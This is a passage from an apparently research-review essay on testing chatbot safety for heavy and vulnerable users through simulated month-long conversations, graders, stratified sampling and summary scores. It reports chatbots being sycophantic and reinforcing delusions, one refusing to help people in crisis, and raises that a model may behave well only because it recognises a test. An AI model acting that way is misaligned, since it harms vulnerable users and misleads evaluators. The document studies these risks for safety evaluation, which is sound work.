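### Coverage differs by harm

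Premise 4 is weakest for people who persistently try to misuse a model. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI used automated attackers that adapt to the model's replies over several turns. It then calculated how often the model resisted every one of a given number of attempts. This directly measures how the risk grows with persistence. OpenAI has also trained Astra so that it can refuse more readily when the company has flagged a user as potentially high-risk.

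Developers now test more than single messages when they evaluate how models handle suicide, self-harm and violence, and OpenAI tests whether ChatGPT can connect warning signs across conversations. The unanswered questions are how long those conversations are and whether the results hold when ChatGPT has stored months of ordinary memories.

Developers test less for delusions and dependence over long periods than for other harms, even though these are the harms most likely to need long use to develop. OpenAI's work on linked conversations covers only self-harm and harm to others. In May 2026, OpenAI discussed extending this work and gave biology and cybersecurity as examples. Testing replies for emotional reliance has been a standard part of OpenAI's safety testing since October 2025. Anthropic's audits cover the encouragement of delusions over dozens of exchanges, a length that someone like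 Allan Brooks would pass on the first day.

Earlier tests have also concentrated on emergencies, as OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) acknowledges. It presents a benchmark, developed with help from more than 80 licensed mental health experts, that covers realistic conversations about everyday stress and difficult relationships as well as crises. Including everyday conversations is useful for heavy users, because dependence probably develops more often over hundreds of ordinary conversations than from one emergency.

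## How long-term use can be simulated

Researchers use simulated users because a developer can't ask a person in crisis to spend a month with an untested chatbot. Many of their tests stop after 10 to 30 turns, but in 2026 a few researchers linked dozens of conversations across simulated weeks.

### From a written profile to a scored conversation

The first step is to describe the user. *Vulnerability-Amplifying Interaction Loops* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026) combines five psychological vulnerabilities, such as psychosis and depression, with six aims, such as getting the chatbot to confirm a belief or approve a risky plan. The result is 30 profiles for a test called SIM-VAIL. *VERA-MH* (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2026) focuses on suicide. Its 100 profiles cover high, medium and low risk, and include a control group of ten at no risk.

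*Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions* (Archiwaranguprok, Albrecht and colleagues, 2025) starts from 18 reported cases of harm linked to chatbots. In one, police shot a man who believed that a company had killed his AI companion. The researchers kept what the chatbot did wrong in each case and varied the user's age, gender and income to produce 2,160 scenarios. Using reported cases ties the test to real events but leaves out unreported kinds of harm.

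Next, a language model plays the user. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues had GPT-5 write all the user's messages in advance, with symptoms that worsened in stages taken from clinical research. The simulated users in SIM-VAIL and VERA-MH instead respond to each reply. *The Slow Drift of Support* (Cheng, Kang and colleagues, 2026) tested both approaches with the same 50 virtual patients. In one version, the patient followed a planned path of rising pressure whatever the chatbot wrote. In the other, a planner looked for the weak point in each reply and chose the patient's next move. In this version, a patient who had recently stopped drinking and distrusted doctors got Gemini 2.5 Flash to agree to be his strict, confidential support every night.

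A grader then scores the replies. SIM-VAIL's grader scores every turn on 13 dimensions of risk, including encouraging dependence and mishandling self-harm. VERA-MH's grader rates the whole conversation by answering up to 35 questions, most of them yes or no, and each answer determines the next question. These answers make it clear what went wrong, but scoring every turn makes it easier to find the point in the conversation where it happened.

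The chatbot's earlier replies matter as well as its last one. Two conversations might both end with the chatbot recommending a doctor, even if in one it first spent eight turns agreeing that the user's family was plotting against him. Testers can measure when the chatbot first fails, how quickly risk rises, and whether the chatbot recovers.

### What the tests found

| Test | Turns per conversation | Models | Main result | Human check |
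|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIM-VAIL, by Weilnhammer and colleagues | Up to 10, median 8 | Nine; Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best and Grok 4 worst | Risk rose over the conversation | 27 clinicians rated realism and safety |
| VERA-MH, by Belli and colleagues | Up to 30 | Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, Grok 4 | Separate ratings on five dimensions | Agreement of at least 0.77 between clinicians and grader |
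| Case-based test, by Archiwaranguprok and colleagues | About 18 on average | GPT-5, Llama 4 Maverick, Gemma 3, Euryale | 37% of graded replies made matters worse | A researcher with a psychology background checked some scenarios, but no clinicians checked the grades |
| Slow-drift test, by Cheng and colleagues | Up to 20 | DeepSeek-Chat, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Grok 3 | The chatbot crossed a boundary in about 88% of conversations | The researchers reviewed logs from 20 of the 50 patients |

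Developers have since replaced most of these models, so the results are more useful for judging the methods than for judging current chatbots. VERA-MH has no overall score. epachesky's *How do we understand when AI chatbots fail* cites a figure of 10–30% of responses with "high potential for harm", but that figure comes from a separate validation study and may not apply to the four models in the table.

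In SIM-VAIL, risk rose most steeply for users with psychosis or mania. Part of the rise in the original analysis may come from how the researchers scored conversations that ended early. The simulated user could stop after drawing out a clear failure, and the researchers then copied the last score forward to turn 10. The 810 conversations contain 6,367 real turns, so about 1,700 of the 8,100 scores (21%) were copies, many presumably of a bad final score. In the study's *Peer Review File*, a reviewer objected that the chatbot might have recovered if the conversation had continued. The revised version satisfied the reviewer.

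The case-based test found the opposite pattern. Among non-neutral replies, 52% helped in the first stage of a crisis and 65% in the fourth, probably because the warning signs became more obvious. In a fifth stage, which only the homicide scenarios had, the share fell to 49%. A model's scores can therefore rise or fall during a conversation because of what the user writes, even if length itself has no effect.

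The slow-drift test shows this too. Chatbots crossed a boundary in 87.3% of conversations with the planned patients and 88% with the adaptive ones. But the first failure came at turn 9.2 on average with the planned patients and at turn 4.6 with the adaptive ones. If the chance of failure were the same at every turn, call it *p*, the average turn of the first failure among conversations that failed within 20 turns would be

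1/*p* − 20(1 − *p*)²⁰ / (1 − (1 − *p*)²⁰).

Both failure rates correspond to a *p* of about 10%, which puts the average failure at about turn 7. Failures came later than that with the planned patients, as expected when pressure builds gradually, and earlier with the adaptive patients. The timing of a failure therefore depends on the simulated user's strategy as well as on the model.

The 88% also reflects the test's strict definition of failure. About half of the failures were absolute reassurances, such as promising that the patient would definitely be fine. Cheng and colleagues argue that such promises can keep an anxiety disorder going, but few people would call a single one severe harm. A reviewer of SIM-VAIL pointed out that people who know little about obsessive-compulsive disorder usually offer reassurance too. The test also found significantly more failures in Chinese than in English,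 so a model's score in one language may not hold in another.

Archiwaranguprok and colleagues sorted 51,693 harmful replies into fifteen failure patterns, which fall into four groups: escalating aggression, minimising distress, supporting people in unhelpful ways, and encouraging eating disorders. A language model named the patterns and gave three of them the same name, "Minimizing Emotional Distress", so the number fifteen is somewhat arbitrary. In one example, a suicidal user set up automatic bill payments, wrote down passwords and left documents for a niece, and Gemma praised these steps as practical and responsible. One pattern consists almost entirely of Llama telling people in crisis that it can't help.

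### Simulating a month of heavy use

The heaviest user in the dated logs that Moore and colleagues collected exchanged about 104 turns a day with the chatbot. At that pace, the user would exchange about 3,100 turns in a month, roughly 100 times the maximum length of a VERA-MH conversation.

Over a month of heavy use, a person opens several threads, keeps some of them going for hours, and comes back after a night's sleep or a week away. The chatbot carries notes from one thread to the next, and the user's beliefs may have changed between visits. Making one conversation longer would not reproduce these conditions.

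Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) come closest to simulating long-term use in *Long-Term Simulation Exposes Cognitive-Developmental Risks in AI Companions*. They tested six models with simulated users aged 3 to 29 over 30 days, with up to seven turns a day, or up to 210 in total. At the end of each day, a model condensed the conversation into factual notes, and the next day began with the three most relevant notes from all previous days.

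The simulated users also had psychological variables, such as separation anxiety, on a scale from 0 to 1. After each day, a model adjusted these variables according to what had happened in the conversation:

new value = old value + change, with a change of at most 0.2 in either direction.

Another step turned the numbers into an inner monologue that guided what the user wrote the next day. The limit of 0.2 prevents large overnight changes, but a user could still go from no separation anxiety to the maximum in five days.

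Shen and colleagues conclude that short tests overestimate safety and that estimates stabilize only after about 140 turns, or 20 days. Their main evidence is the share of trials in which the average safety score so far was at least as high as the score on day 1. By day 30, this share had fallen to between 37.5% and 55.6%, depending on the model. This evidence is weaker than it looks because the share starts at 100% by definition, so it could not have risen.

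But if scores went up and down at random with no overall decline, about half of the trials would still end below their first score. Even more could do so if many trials started with the top score of 4, because an average can match that only if every day is perfect. An average over 20 days also changes little when a few more days are added, which could explain why the estimates settled around then. Comparing the first five days with the last five would better test whether the models became less safe.

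*Remembering Is Not Enough* (Min, Chandra and colleagues, 2026) simulated fewer kinds of people but based them on the donated chatbot histories of 22 real people, who had a median of 364 conversations each. A model played versions of these people through 60 linked conversations with Google's Gemma 4. Gemma 4 could save or delete dated notes, which let it track how much time had passed.

Halfway through each simulation, the user had a crisis involving suicidal thoughts, self-harm or anxiety. In some, the user brought it up again later. Some of these users were recovering, some were stuck, and some claimed to be fine while still showing signs of distress.

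After these crisis conversations, 7.4% of the assistant's advice came too early, for instance by urging long-term plans on someone who still needed help calming down, compared with 2.3% in matched calm stretches of the same simulations. The assistant rarely gave plainly bad advice, but it often left out support that clinicians expected, such as following up or planning the next step. When the user never mentioned the crisis again, the assistant left out such support in 59–83% of the conversations assessed, depending on the type of crisis.

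The user's recovery followed randomly chosen scripts, however, so the assistant could not bring about a recovery or a relapse.

Other researchers have simulated some features of a month of use. *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* covers 30 days, but with one fixed message a day. *From Recall to Forgetting* (2026) simulates users whose preferences and plans change over weeks or months, with about 16 turns per conversation, but it tests memory, not safety. *Embedded AI Companion System on Edge Devices* (2026) simulates sessions of one to three hours with longer breaks in between. None of these tests combines thousands of turns, realistic memory and a user who responds to the chatbot.

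The user's changing beliefs are probably the hardest part to get right. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) models them mathematically, with a user who updates beliefs exactly as probability theory prescribes. In a simplified version, the user thinks that the chatbot is 1.2 times as likely to agree with a true claim as with a false one. After *k* agreements,

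odds that the claim is true = starting odds × 1.2ᵏ.

Someone who starts out 1% sure of a conspiracy would be about 49% sure after the chatbot agrees 25 times and 99% sure after 50. If the chatbot agrees with everything, its agreement isn't evidence, but the user doesn't know that. A tester could track the user's confidence in each important belief this way and tell the model playing the user how certain to sound.

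Cost is less of an obstacle than it might seem. Belli and colleagues estimate that testing one provider costs about $220 for 200 conversations of up to 30 turns, or at most 6,000 turns in total. A month of 3,000 turns is half that maximum, but the model has to reprocess the earlier turns in the thread for each reply, so the total amount of text it processes is roughly proportional to *n*(*n* + 1)/2 for a thread of *n* turns.

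By this measure, 30 daily threads of 100 turns each require about 1.6 times as much processing as a full-length run of VERA-MH. At similar prices, they would cost roughly $360 for one simulated user and $36,000 for a hundred. A single thread of 3,000 turns would require about 48 times as much processing as VERA-MH, unless the product condensed the older messages. A large developer could afford the daily threads, but running several versions of each user for every new model would multiply the cost.

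### Whether simulated users are realistic

Simulated users can write convincing individual messages. Clinicians rated the realism of SIM-VAIL's messages 4.14 out of 5 on average. Min and colleagues asked reviewers whether messages fitted a person's profile, without telling them that the person had written half of the messages. The reviewers accepted 87.9% of the simulated messages and 88.0% of the real ones. With about 150 judgments of each kind, the study could have missed a difference of up to about seven percentage points. A message can also fit someone's profile without sounding like them.

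It is harder to judge whether a simulated user behaves realistically over a long period. The first simulated users in VERA-MH wrote polished messages of several paragraphs and thanked the chatbot profusely. The researchers changed the instructions so that users would leave if they thought the chatbot had nothing more to offer, and many then left in apparent frustration. That may be realistic for most people, but the heaviest users keep talking. Belli and colleagues also question whether realism should be judged by clinicians, who may know therapy transcripts better than chatbot conversations, in which people tend to write more directly.

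A simulated user may also be too persistent. Weilnhammer and colleagues took 518 conversations, left out the few from Claude Sonnet 4.5, and replaced the first seriously concerning reply in each of the rest with a safer one. When the conversations continued, this change made the chatbot's later replies less concerning than in an unchanged version. On a ten-point scale of concern, the next reply scored 0.68 points lower, and the reply five turns later scored 0.42 points lower.

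The simulated users became only very slightly less forceful, because their instructions were to keep pursuing their aim. A real person might have calmed down, argued or closed the app. The University of Oxford, where some of the researchers work, warns that such adversarial tests do not show how often concerning replies occur in ordinary use.

The tested model may also notice that the user is simulated, as Claude seems to have done in many of Anthropic's audits. A simulated month gives it more chances to notice, for example if the user never makes a typo or talks only about the crisis. Shen and colleagues mixed everyday scenes with scenes designed to draw out risky replies, which should make the test less obvious. Developers could also ask the model to tell real conversations from simulated ones. If it did no better than chance, they would have less reason to suspect that it behaved well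 only because it recognised a test.

### Whether the scores are accurate and predict harm

Graders agree moderately well with experts on short stretches of conversation. SIM-VAIL's grader had a correlation of 0.49 with clinicians' ratings of how concerning a reply was, while the clinicians' ratings had a correlation of only 0.41 with each other. If the clinicians' disagreements are random, even a perfect grader would have a correlation of only √0.41, or about 0.64, with a single clinician.

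Graders also did fairly well in tests with more detailed instructions. VERA-MH's grader agreed with clinicians about as well as the clinicians agreed with each other. Shen and colleagues compared grader ratings of 100 episodes with the consensus of three experts and found agreement of 0.79, where 1 is perfect.

These checks covered a single exchange, one simulated day or a conversation of up to 30 turns. They do not show that a grader reading 300 turns could notice that the chatbot had abandoned a warning it gave at turn 40. Testers could measure this by planting known failures at different points in long transcripts and counting how many the grader finds.

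Researchers who simulate long-term use also have to decide how much of the conversation the grader should see. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues gave the grader a description of the scenario but hid the earlier messages, so that a chatbot's previous behaviour would not influence the score for its latest reply. But a grader without the history can't detect repetition, and Belli and colleagues point out that a reply that is safe once may be harmful if the chatbot gives it many times. Grading each reply both with and without the history would show how much the history changes the scores.

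False alarms also build up over a simulated month. A grader with a 1% false alarm rate would wrongly flag about 30 safe replies in 3,000 turns, so testers would need to compare the flag rates early and late in the month or have people check the flagged replies.

The biggest uncertainty is whether a bad score predicts harm to real people. Min and colleagues did not measure anyone's wellbeing, and simulated users have no real lives that could get worse. Researchers could test this with donated chat histories from people who later came to harm and from similar people who did not. They would build a profile from each person's first month, simulate the second month with the same chatbot, and see whether the simulations went worse for the people who were harmed. They would need many more histories from harmed users than the 19 that Moore and colleagues collected.

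### Replaying real conversations instead

Replay tests, such as Anthropic's and *DelusionEval* from Moore and colleagues, avoid some of these problems because real people wrote the messages. But those people were responding to a different chatbot, so their messages may not fit the replies of the model being tested. For example, if the new model tells a man that his neighbours are probably not watching him, his next message in the log might still thank the chatbot for believing him.

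Messages written in advance have the same weakness. Results from Cheng and colleagues suggest that fixed messages can be enough to find out whether a model will eventually fail, but may give a poor estimate of how soon. Their adaptive patients were also designed to be more aggressive, so the ability to respond may not explain the whole difference.

Replay also preserves the old chatbot's influence. *The Dynamics of Delusion* found that in the logs of harmed users, users tended to cause sharp, immediate increases in delusional content, while chatbots kept it going for longer. Over time, the strongest influence was that of the chatbot's earlier messages on its own later ones. A replay test gives the new model those earlier messages as part of the conversation, so it can't show whether the new model would have encouraged the delusion on its own.

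Developers could combine the two methods by replaying a real conversation up to turn 200 and then having a simulated user imitate that person and continue it with the new model. To check the imitation, they could hide the person's last 20 messages, have the simulated user write its own in response to the original chatbot's replies, and compare the two sets. If the simulated user gives up a delusion more easily than the real person did, the test will make the new model look safer than it is.

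## How evaluations could be weighted toward rare, high-risk users

Simulated and replayed conversations can show how a model treats heavy users, but a developer still has to decide how many such users to test and how much weight to give their results. Survey statisticians have long had a good method for sampling small groups. Choosing a summary score is harder, because two reasonable scores can rank the same two models differently on safety.

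### Sampling rare users on purpose

Suppose a developer wants to compare two models, A and B, and divides its users into four groups by use and vulnerability. It samples and scores each group, or stratum, separately. Each test case pairs one user's recent history with the chatbot with a risky message for the model to answer. A grader marks the reply as safe or unsafe. The numbers in this example are invented.

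| Group | Share of users | Cases in a random sample | Cases in a stratified sample | Unsafe replies, Model A | Unsafe replies, Model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither heavy nor vulnerable | 94% | 9,400 | 8,000 | 0.5% | 0.6% |
| Heavy only | 0.85% | 85 | 300 | 1% | 1% |
| Vulnerable only | 5% | 500 | 1,400 | 2% | 3% |
| Heavy and vulnerable | 0.15% | 15 | 300 | 10% | 4% |

The smallest group is as rare as the ChatGPT users who, by OpenAI's estimate, show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent in a given week. A random sample of 10,000 users would include about 15 people from this group. Model A fails 10% of the group's cases, but it would have a 21% chance of passing all 15. The developer would have to randomly sample 200,000 users to get about 300 people from the group.

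The stratified sample also has 10,000 cases, but it includes 300 from the smallest group. The developer can start looking for them in usage records, which already show who the heavy users are. In this example, 15% of heavy users are vulnerable, so the developer would have to screen about 2,000 heavy users instead of 200,000 users of all kinds.

The stratified sample contains far too many high-risk people to represent the platform. Model A would fail about 1% of its cases, although its average failure rate across users is lower. To recover that average, the developer multiplies each group's failure rate by the group's real share of users:

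average = 0.94 × 0.5% + 0.0085 × 1% + 0.05 × 2% + 0.0015 × 10% ≈ 0.59%.

This barely reduces the precision of Model A's average, which has a margin of error of about ±0.15 percentage points with either sample. For the smallest group, the margin of error shrinks from about ±15 points to ±3.4.

### What 300 cases can establish

If a model fails a fraction *p* of cases, its chance of passing all of *n* independent cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. That chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. A tester who sees no failures in *n* cases can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*, which is known as the "rule of three".

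After 300 cases without a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate is 1%. For the 15 cases in the random sample, it would be about 18%, so a perfect score on them would be very weak evidence of a low failure rate. To show that the rate is below 1 in 1,000, the developer would need 3,000 cases without a failure, and finding that many by random sampling would require two million users.

The rule assumes that the cases are independent, which is doubtful if many come from the same person. Suppose 300 cases come from six people, with 50 each. If the correlation between results from the same person is 0.2, the cases are worth only

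300 / (1 + 49 × 0.2) ≈ 28

independent ones, and the limit rises from 1% to about 11%. Histories from 300 different people are therefore much more useful than 50 excerpts from each of six. The same applies to simulated users.

Even if at most 1% of replies to risky messages are unsafe, a heavy user who sends 20 such messages in a month could still have an 18% chance of getting at least one unsafe reply that month.

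### Four summary scores

Developers often want a single number for each model. The table applies four possible scores to the invented data.

| Score | Model A | Model B | Safer model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over all users | 0.59% | 0.73% | A |
| Worst stratum | 10% | 4% | B |
| Average over the worst 5% of users | 2.2% | 3.0% | A |
| Expected harm per 100 cases, weighted by severity | 3.0 points | 2.7 points | B |

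Model A has the better average because it does slightly better with the large group of ordinary users. The smallest group contributes only 0.015 percentage points to Model A's average, so the developer could eliminate every failure in that group and barely change the score.

The worst-stratum score, by contrast, ignores everyone outside the group with the highest failure rate. It is also unreliable when there are many small groups. Suppose a model's true failure rate is 2% in each of 20 groups, and testers run 30 cases per group. There is a 92% chance that at least one group will have a measured failure rate of 6.7% or more. The developer might then spend months trying to fix a difference caused by chance.

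The average over the worst few percent is called conditional value at risk, a measure that banks use for rare, large losses. To calculate it here, the developer ranks users by their group's failure rate and averages over the worst 5%. For Model A, these are all of the heavy and vulnerable users and most of the vulnerable light users:

(0.15 × 10% + 4.85 × 2%) / 5 ≈ 2.2%.

This score depends on the cutoff the developer chooses. For the worst 5%, Model A looks safer. For the worst 1%, the models are almost tied at 3.2%, and for the worst 0.5%, Model B looks safer, at 3.3% compared with 4.4% for Model A. A developer who chose the cutoff after seeing the results could choose which model looks safer.

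For the severity-weighted score, the developer decides how bad an unsafe reply would be for each kind of user. In this example, an unsafe reply counts as 1 point for a user who isn't vulnerable, 10 for a vulnerable light user and 100 for a vulnerable heavy user, who may have nobody else to ask. Multiplying each group's failure rate by its share and its points gives the expected harm. This score comes closest to what a safety team cares about, but it depends the most on judgment.

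The safest course is to publish the failure rate, number of cases and share of users for every stratum, so that readers can calculate whichever score they prefer. If the developer also wants to report a single score, it should choose the formula before testing.

### Risk per reply and risk per month

The average in the table counts each user once, but heavy and vulnerable users may send risky messages far more often than others. The next table adds an invented monthly rate of risky messages and counts the unsafe replies among 100,000 users.

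| Group | Users | Risky messages per user each month | Unsafe replies, Model A | Unsafe replies, Model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither heavy nor vulnerable | 94,000 | 0.1 | 47 | 56 |
| Heavy only | 850 | 1 | 9 | 9 |
| Vulnerable only | 5,000 | 1 | 100 | 150 |
| Heavy and vulnerable | 150 | 20 | 300 | 120 |
| Total | 100,000 | | 456 | 335 |

Averaging over messages instead of users makes Model B look safer. Of all replies to risky messages, 1.8% are unsafe with Model B, compared with 2.5% with Model A.

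The difference between groups is much clearer when unsafe replies are counted per user-month, meaning one person's use over one month. A vulnerable heavy user can expect two unsafe replies a month from Model A and 0.8 from Model B. If failures are independent, the chance of at least one is 88% with Model A and 56% with Model B. For a vulnerable light user, the chance is only 2% or 3%.

Developers should report this rate because a model can affect how much people use it. If a new model gives 20% fewer unsafe replies per message but people send it 50% more messages, they will receive 20% more unsafe replies a month, even though the model's safety score per reply has improved. An increase in use of this size is plausible, since participants in the four-week ChatGPT trial who had the engaging voice spent about 42% more time with the chatbot than those who typed.

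If a developer closes the accounts of people in crisis, its monthly rate will fall, even if those people move to a chatbot with weaker safeguards. Developers should publish the rate per reply alongside the monthly rate to help readers distinguish such a fall from a real improvement in the model.

### Whether the grader knows who is asking

Even with a well-designed sample, an evaluation can miss a problem if the grader has no information about the user. For example, advice to save money by skipping lunch may be harmless for most people but dangerous for someone recovering from an eating disorder.

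In *Safe for Whom?* (2025), Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues measured how much this knowledge changes safety scores. They used language models to turn about 2,700 Reddit posts on health and personal finance into general questions that anyone might ask. The final set had six questions on each of eight themes, such as managing debt.

The researchers then recruited people with professional experience in healthcare or financial advice to invent clients with low, medium and high vulnerability. The highly vulnerable clients had several problems at once, such as debt, isolation and chronic illness. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered the questions without any information about the client.

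Another language model, OpenAI's o3, rated each answer from 1 (highly dangerous) to 7 (exceptionally safe). It rated each answer twice, once for a generic user and once with a particular client's profile.

| Client's vulnerability | Score without the profile | Score with the profile |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 5 | 5–6 |
| Medium, finance | 5 | About 5 |
| Medium, health | 5 | 4 |
| High | 5 | 3 |

The scores are approximate, but the same pattern appeared for all three models and both subjects. The same answers that had scored as "safe" scored as "somewhat unsafe" for highly vulnerable clients.

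People often say something about themselves when they ask a chatbot for advice. The researchers therefore added one, three or five facts about the client to each question and collected new answers. They tried the facts that professionals considered most relevant, and the facts that regular chatbot users said they would be most likely to mention. The two lists were similar, sharing on average 4.5 of the top five facts for health and 3.75 for finance.

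This raised scores for highly vulnerable clients slightly, from 3 to almost 4, but they were still about a point lower when the grader had the full profile. A user who mentions some important facts may therefore still receive unsuitable advice because of what they leave out.

Kempermann and colleagues did not check o3's ratings against those of human experts, which is the study's main weakness. A profile full of debt and illness might lead o3 to rate any advice as dangerous. They consider the consistent pattern preliminary evidence that o3 is reliable, but because o3 rated everything, its own bias could produce the same consistency. However, low-vulnerability scores stayed the same or rose, which is some evidence against the idea that o3 lowers its scores whenever it gets more information.

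The study tested only single questions, without long-term memory. A heavy user's history may contain many facts that a first message lacks, so the model might give that person better advice than it would give a stranger. But long histories and memories can also make models more sycophantic, and only a test that includes both effects can show which is stronger.

### Objections to weighting

One worry is that developers will make chatbots more cautious with everyone to protect a few people. In the invented example, switching from Model A to Model B would prevent 180 unsafe replies a month to the 150 heavy and vulnerable users. If the switch also made the chatbot needlessly refuse 0.1% of harmless messages, the 94,000 ordinary users would receive 3,760 extra refusals a month, assuming each sent 40 harmless messages. That is about 21 extra refusals for every unsafe reply prevented.

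Many people would accept 21 refused recipes to prevent one reply that encouraged suicide, but probably not to prevent one overconfident reassurance. Developers should therefore measure needless refusals in every stratum. The trade-off may also be avoidable. OpenAI's safety summaries rarely seem to affect everyday chats, probably because the extra caution depends on earlier warning signs.

Another objection is that testers can't reliably identify people with a rare condition. Suppose a detector finds 90% of vulnerable people and wrongly flags 10% of everyone else. Among the 1,000 heavy users in the example, 150 of whom are vulnerable, it would flag 135 people correctly and 85 wrongly, so 61% of its flags would be correct. But false alarms build up when a detector reads every message. If each heavy user sent 2,000 messages and the false alarm rate was 0.1% per message, as in the earlier example,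 only about 16% of the flagged users would be vulnerable.

These mistakes would make Model A look too safe. The flagged users would mostly be people for whom it fails 1% of the time, so its measured failure rate for the group would be about 2.4% instead of 10%. Clinicians could confirm each case before the developer includes it, but they would have to review about 1,900 flagged histories to find 300 real cases.

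A detector can be good enough to select test cases and still be too unreliable for deciding how to treat users. Wrongly including a healthy person in a test wastes a case, while wrongly alerting a user's parents or the police may do serious harm.

Severity weights require judgment, since nobody can say whether one unsafe reply is 100 times as bad as another. The plain average also requires judgment, because it treats every unsafe reply as equally bad. The developer can check whether the choice of weight changes which model is safer. In the example, Model B is safer if an unsafe reply to a heavy and vulnerable user counts for more than 66 points, and Model A is safer if it counts for less. People who disagree about the exact weight may still agree on whether it is above or below 66.

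A severity-weighted score also depends heavily on the estimated size of the group. If heavy and vulnerable users were 0.3% of users instead of 0.15%, Model A's plain average would rise only from 0.59% to about 0.61%, but its severity-weighted score would rise by half. A developer that uses severity weights therefore needs better estimates of how common each kind of user is.

The prevention paradox is the strongest objection. If moderate users account for most cases of harm, a developer that concentrates on the heaviest users may prevent fewer cases. Even in the example, vulnerable light users receive more of Model B's unsafe replies (150) than users who are both heavy and vulnerable (120).

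This is a good argument against testing only the heaviest users, but stratified sampling doesn't require that. The sample still contains 9,400 cases from people who aren't heavy users. A developer that had switched to Model B would see from the results that it should probably turn to vulnerable light users next.

### Conversations linked by user

A developer building such a test needs to know how much each person uses the chatbot, whether they show signs of vulnerability, and what they and the chatbot wrote in earlier conversations. The developer can calculate the weights from just the number of people in each group, but needs whole conversation histories to write realistic test cases, and these are among the most private records a company can hold.

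Even with names removed, anyone who knows a user could recognise them from a year of conversations, which may mention their employer, a child's illness and the street where they live. Splitting the history into separate conversations protects privacy better, but it removes the gradual change that the test is meant to include.

Companies can publish the sizes of user groups without revealing anyone's conversations. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI首份青少年报告* (2026), which cites Reuters, OpenAI's first report on teenage users found that they average less than 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT and that fewer than 2% use it for more than three hours continuously. A developer could use such a figure to weight a stratum of long sessions, but would still need to measure that stratum's failure rate separately.

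Companies can also use language models to read the conversations, as in the platform-wide studies. OpenAI has used AI judges to diagnose problems across millions of conversations, including problems that users did not appear to notice. The judges quote evidence and describe the apparent effect on the user. But the company still has to keep and analyse the conversations, which some users may not want.

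### Human review at OpenAI

OpenAI already has investigators who read some users' conversations. According to Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, they originally looked for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but not self-harm or psychological distress, so the company did not see how many disturbing conversations were taking place.

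By August 2025, OpenAI was sending a small team conversations about plans to harm others, and the team could ban accounts. OpenAI did not refer self-harm cases to the police, citing users' privacy.

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes a process in which automated systems flag accounts or conversations, and trained reviewers examine the surrounding conversation and any relevant behaviour over time. OpenAI notifies the police when it finds an imminent and credible risk to others. It may also notify parents if a teenager with a linked account shows signs of acute distress.

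These reviewers can see some of the long-term patterns that a weighted evaluation needs. But they see only cases that an automated system has flagged, so their files can't show how often the system misses someone. To estimate that, OpenAI would also have to review a random sample of heavy users the system hadn't flagged.

Human review is also slow and expensive. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny team that could not keep up with the disturbing content in millions of messages. But confirming 300 cases for a test takes much less work than monitoring a whole platform, so a lack of reviewers need not prevent a weighted evaluation.

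A separate group reads chats to improve ChatGPT's replies. Cox (2026), in *Inside 'Project Lily'*, reports that OpenAI was hiring hundreds of contractors to rate replies in real conversations, which they sometimes see in full, and to make the chatbot less sycophantic. The contractors do not see usernames, and OpenAI tries to remove personal information but acknowledges that sensitive details can get through. Without usernames, a contractor could recognise that a conversation had gone wrong but probably couldn't tell that it was the user's thirtieth that month.

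One person who works with the chats told Cox that users probably don't know that people read them. According to *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* (Constantin, 2026), a 2025 court ruling means that in the European Union, the company that collects personal data has to tell users about such uses. A developer that wants to build safety tests from linked histories could ask users for permission, although people in crisis may be less likely to agree.

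Tests of parental alerts show why an account's history matters. In October 2026, the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* reported that explicit messages about suicide, self-harm or disordered eating triggered no alerts on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent's account. According to 凤凰网, only accounts with several weeks of such conversations triggered alerts.

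OpenAI replied that alerts can take hours to activate after parents link an account, and that most of the tests may have ended before then. The testers answered that some accounts had been linked for long enough. Whoever is right, the safeguard worked better on accounts with a longer history, so testing only new accounts would have underestimated how well it protects persistent users. Developers testing this kind of safeguard should stratify accounts by age as well as by use.

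### Researcher access in the European Union

Outside researchers may soon be able to request some of OpenAI's data under the EU's Digital Services Act, a law on the risks of large online services. On 31 August 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT a "very large online search engine", a category for services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. According to the Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*, OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with additional duties, including assessing risks to minors and to users' physical and mental well-being.

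Kempermann and colleagues, who had anticipated this designation, argue that a company can't properly assess risks to people's well-being with tests that treat all users alike. They also argue that researcher access could allow studies of vulnerable groups using real conversations.

Article 40 of the law lets approved researchers request data to study such risks and check whether a company's safeguards are adequate. It also gives a wider group of researchers access to publicly available data, but that is little help here because ChatGPT conversations are private.

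National regulators decide who gets access and on what terms. They may require researchers to work in a secure physical or virtual environment, according to Van Bael & Bellis' *Delegated Act on Data Access under the DSA* (2025). A researcher could then analyse linked histories without taking copies away. Anyone requesting personal data must also comply with European privacy law, as the Irish regulator Coimisiún na Meán explains in *Vetted Researcher Data Access*. If the work poses a high risk to people's rights, as a study of months of conversations about suicide almost certainly would, the researcher must first assess its effect on their privacy.

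It is unclear whether researchers will be able to request those conversations. The Commission designated ChatGPT for its search function, which has 159.1 million users in the EU, while many people use the chatbot without searching the web. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) argue in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that the chat function could count as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI has to assess. But they point out that the Commission designated Snapchat for its social network and not its messaging service.

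Companies and researchers may also disagree about what counts as data. Annabell (2026), in *Regulating a floating signifier*, finds that the law never defines "data" and that platforms tend to interpret it as anonymous totals and ready-made datasets. The totals could be used to weight a stratified test but not to supply its cases. Researchers who want to study drift should therefore request linked histories explicitly and explain why totals aren't enough.

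### Adverse-event reports

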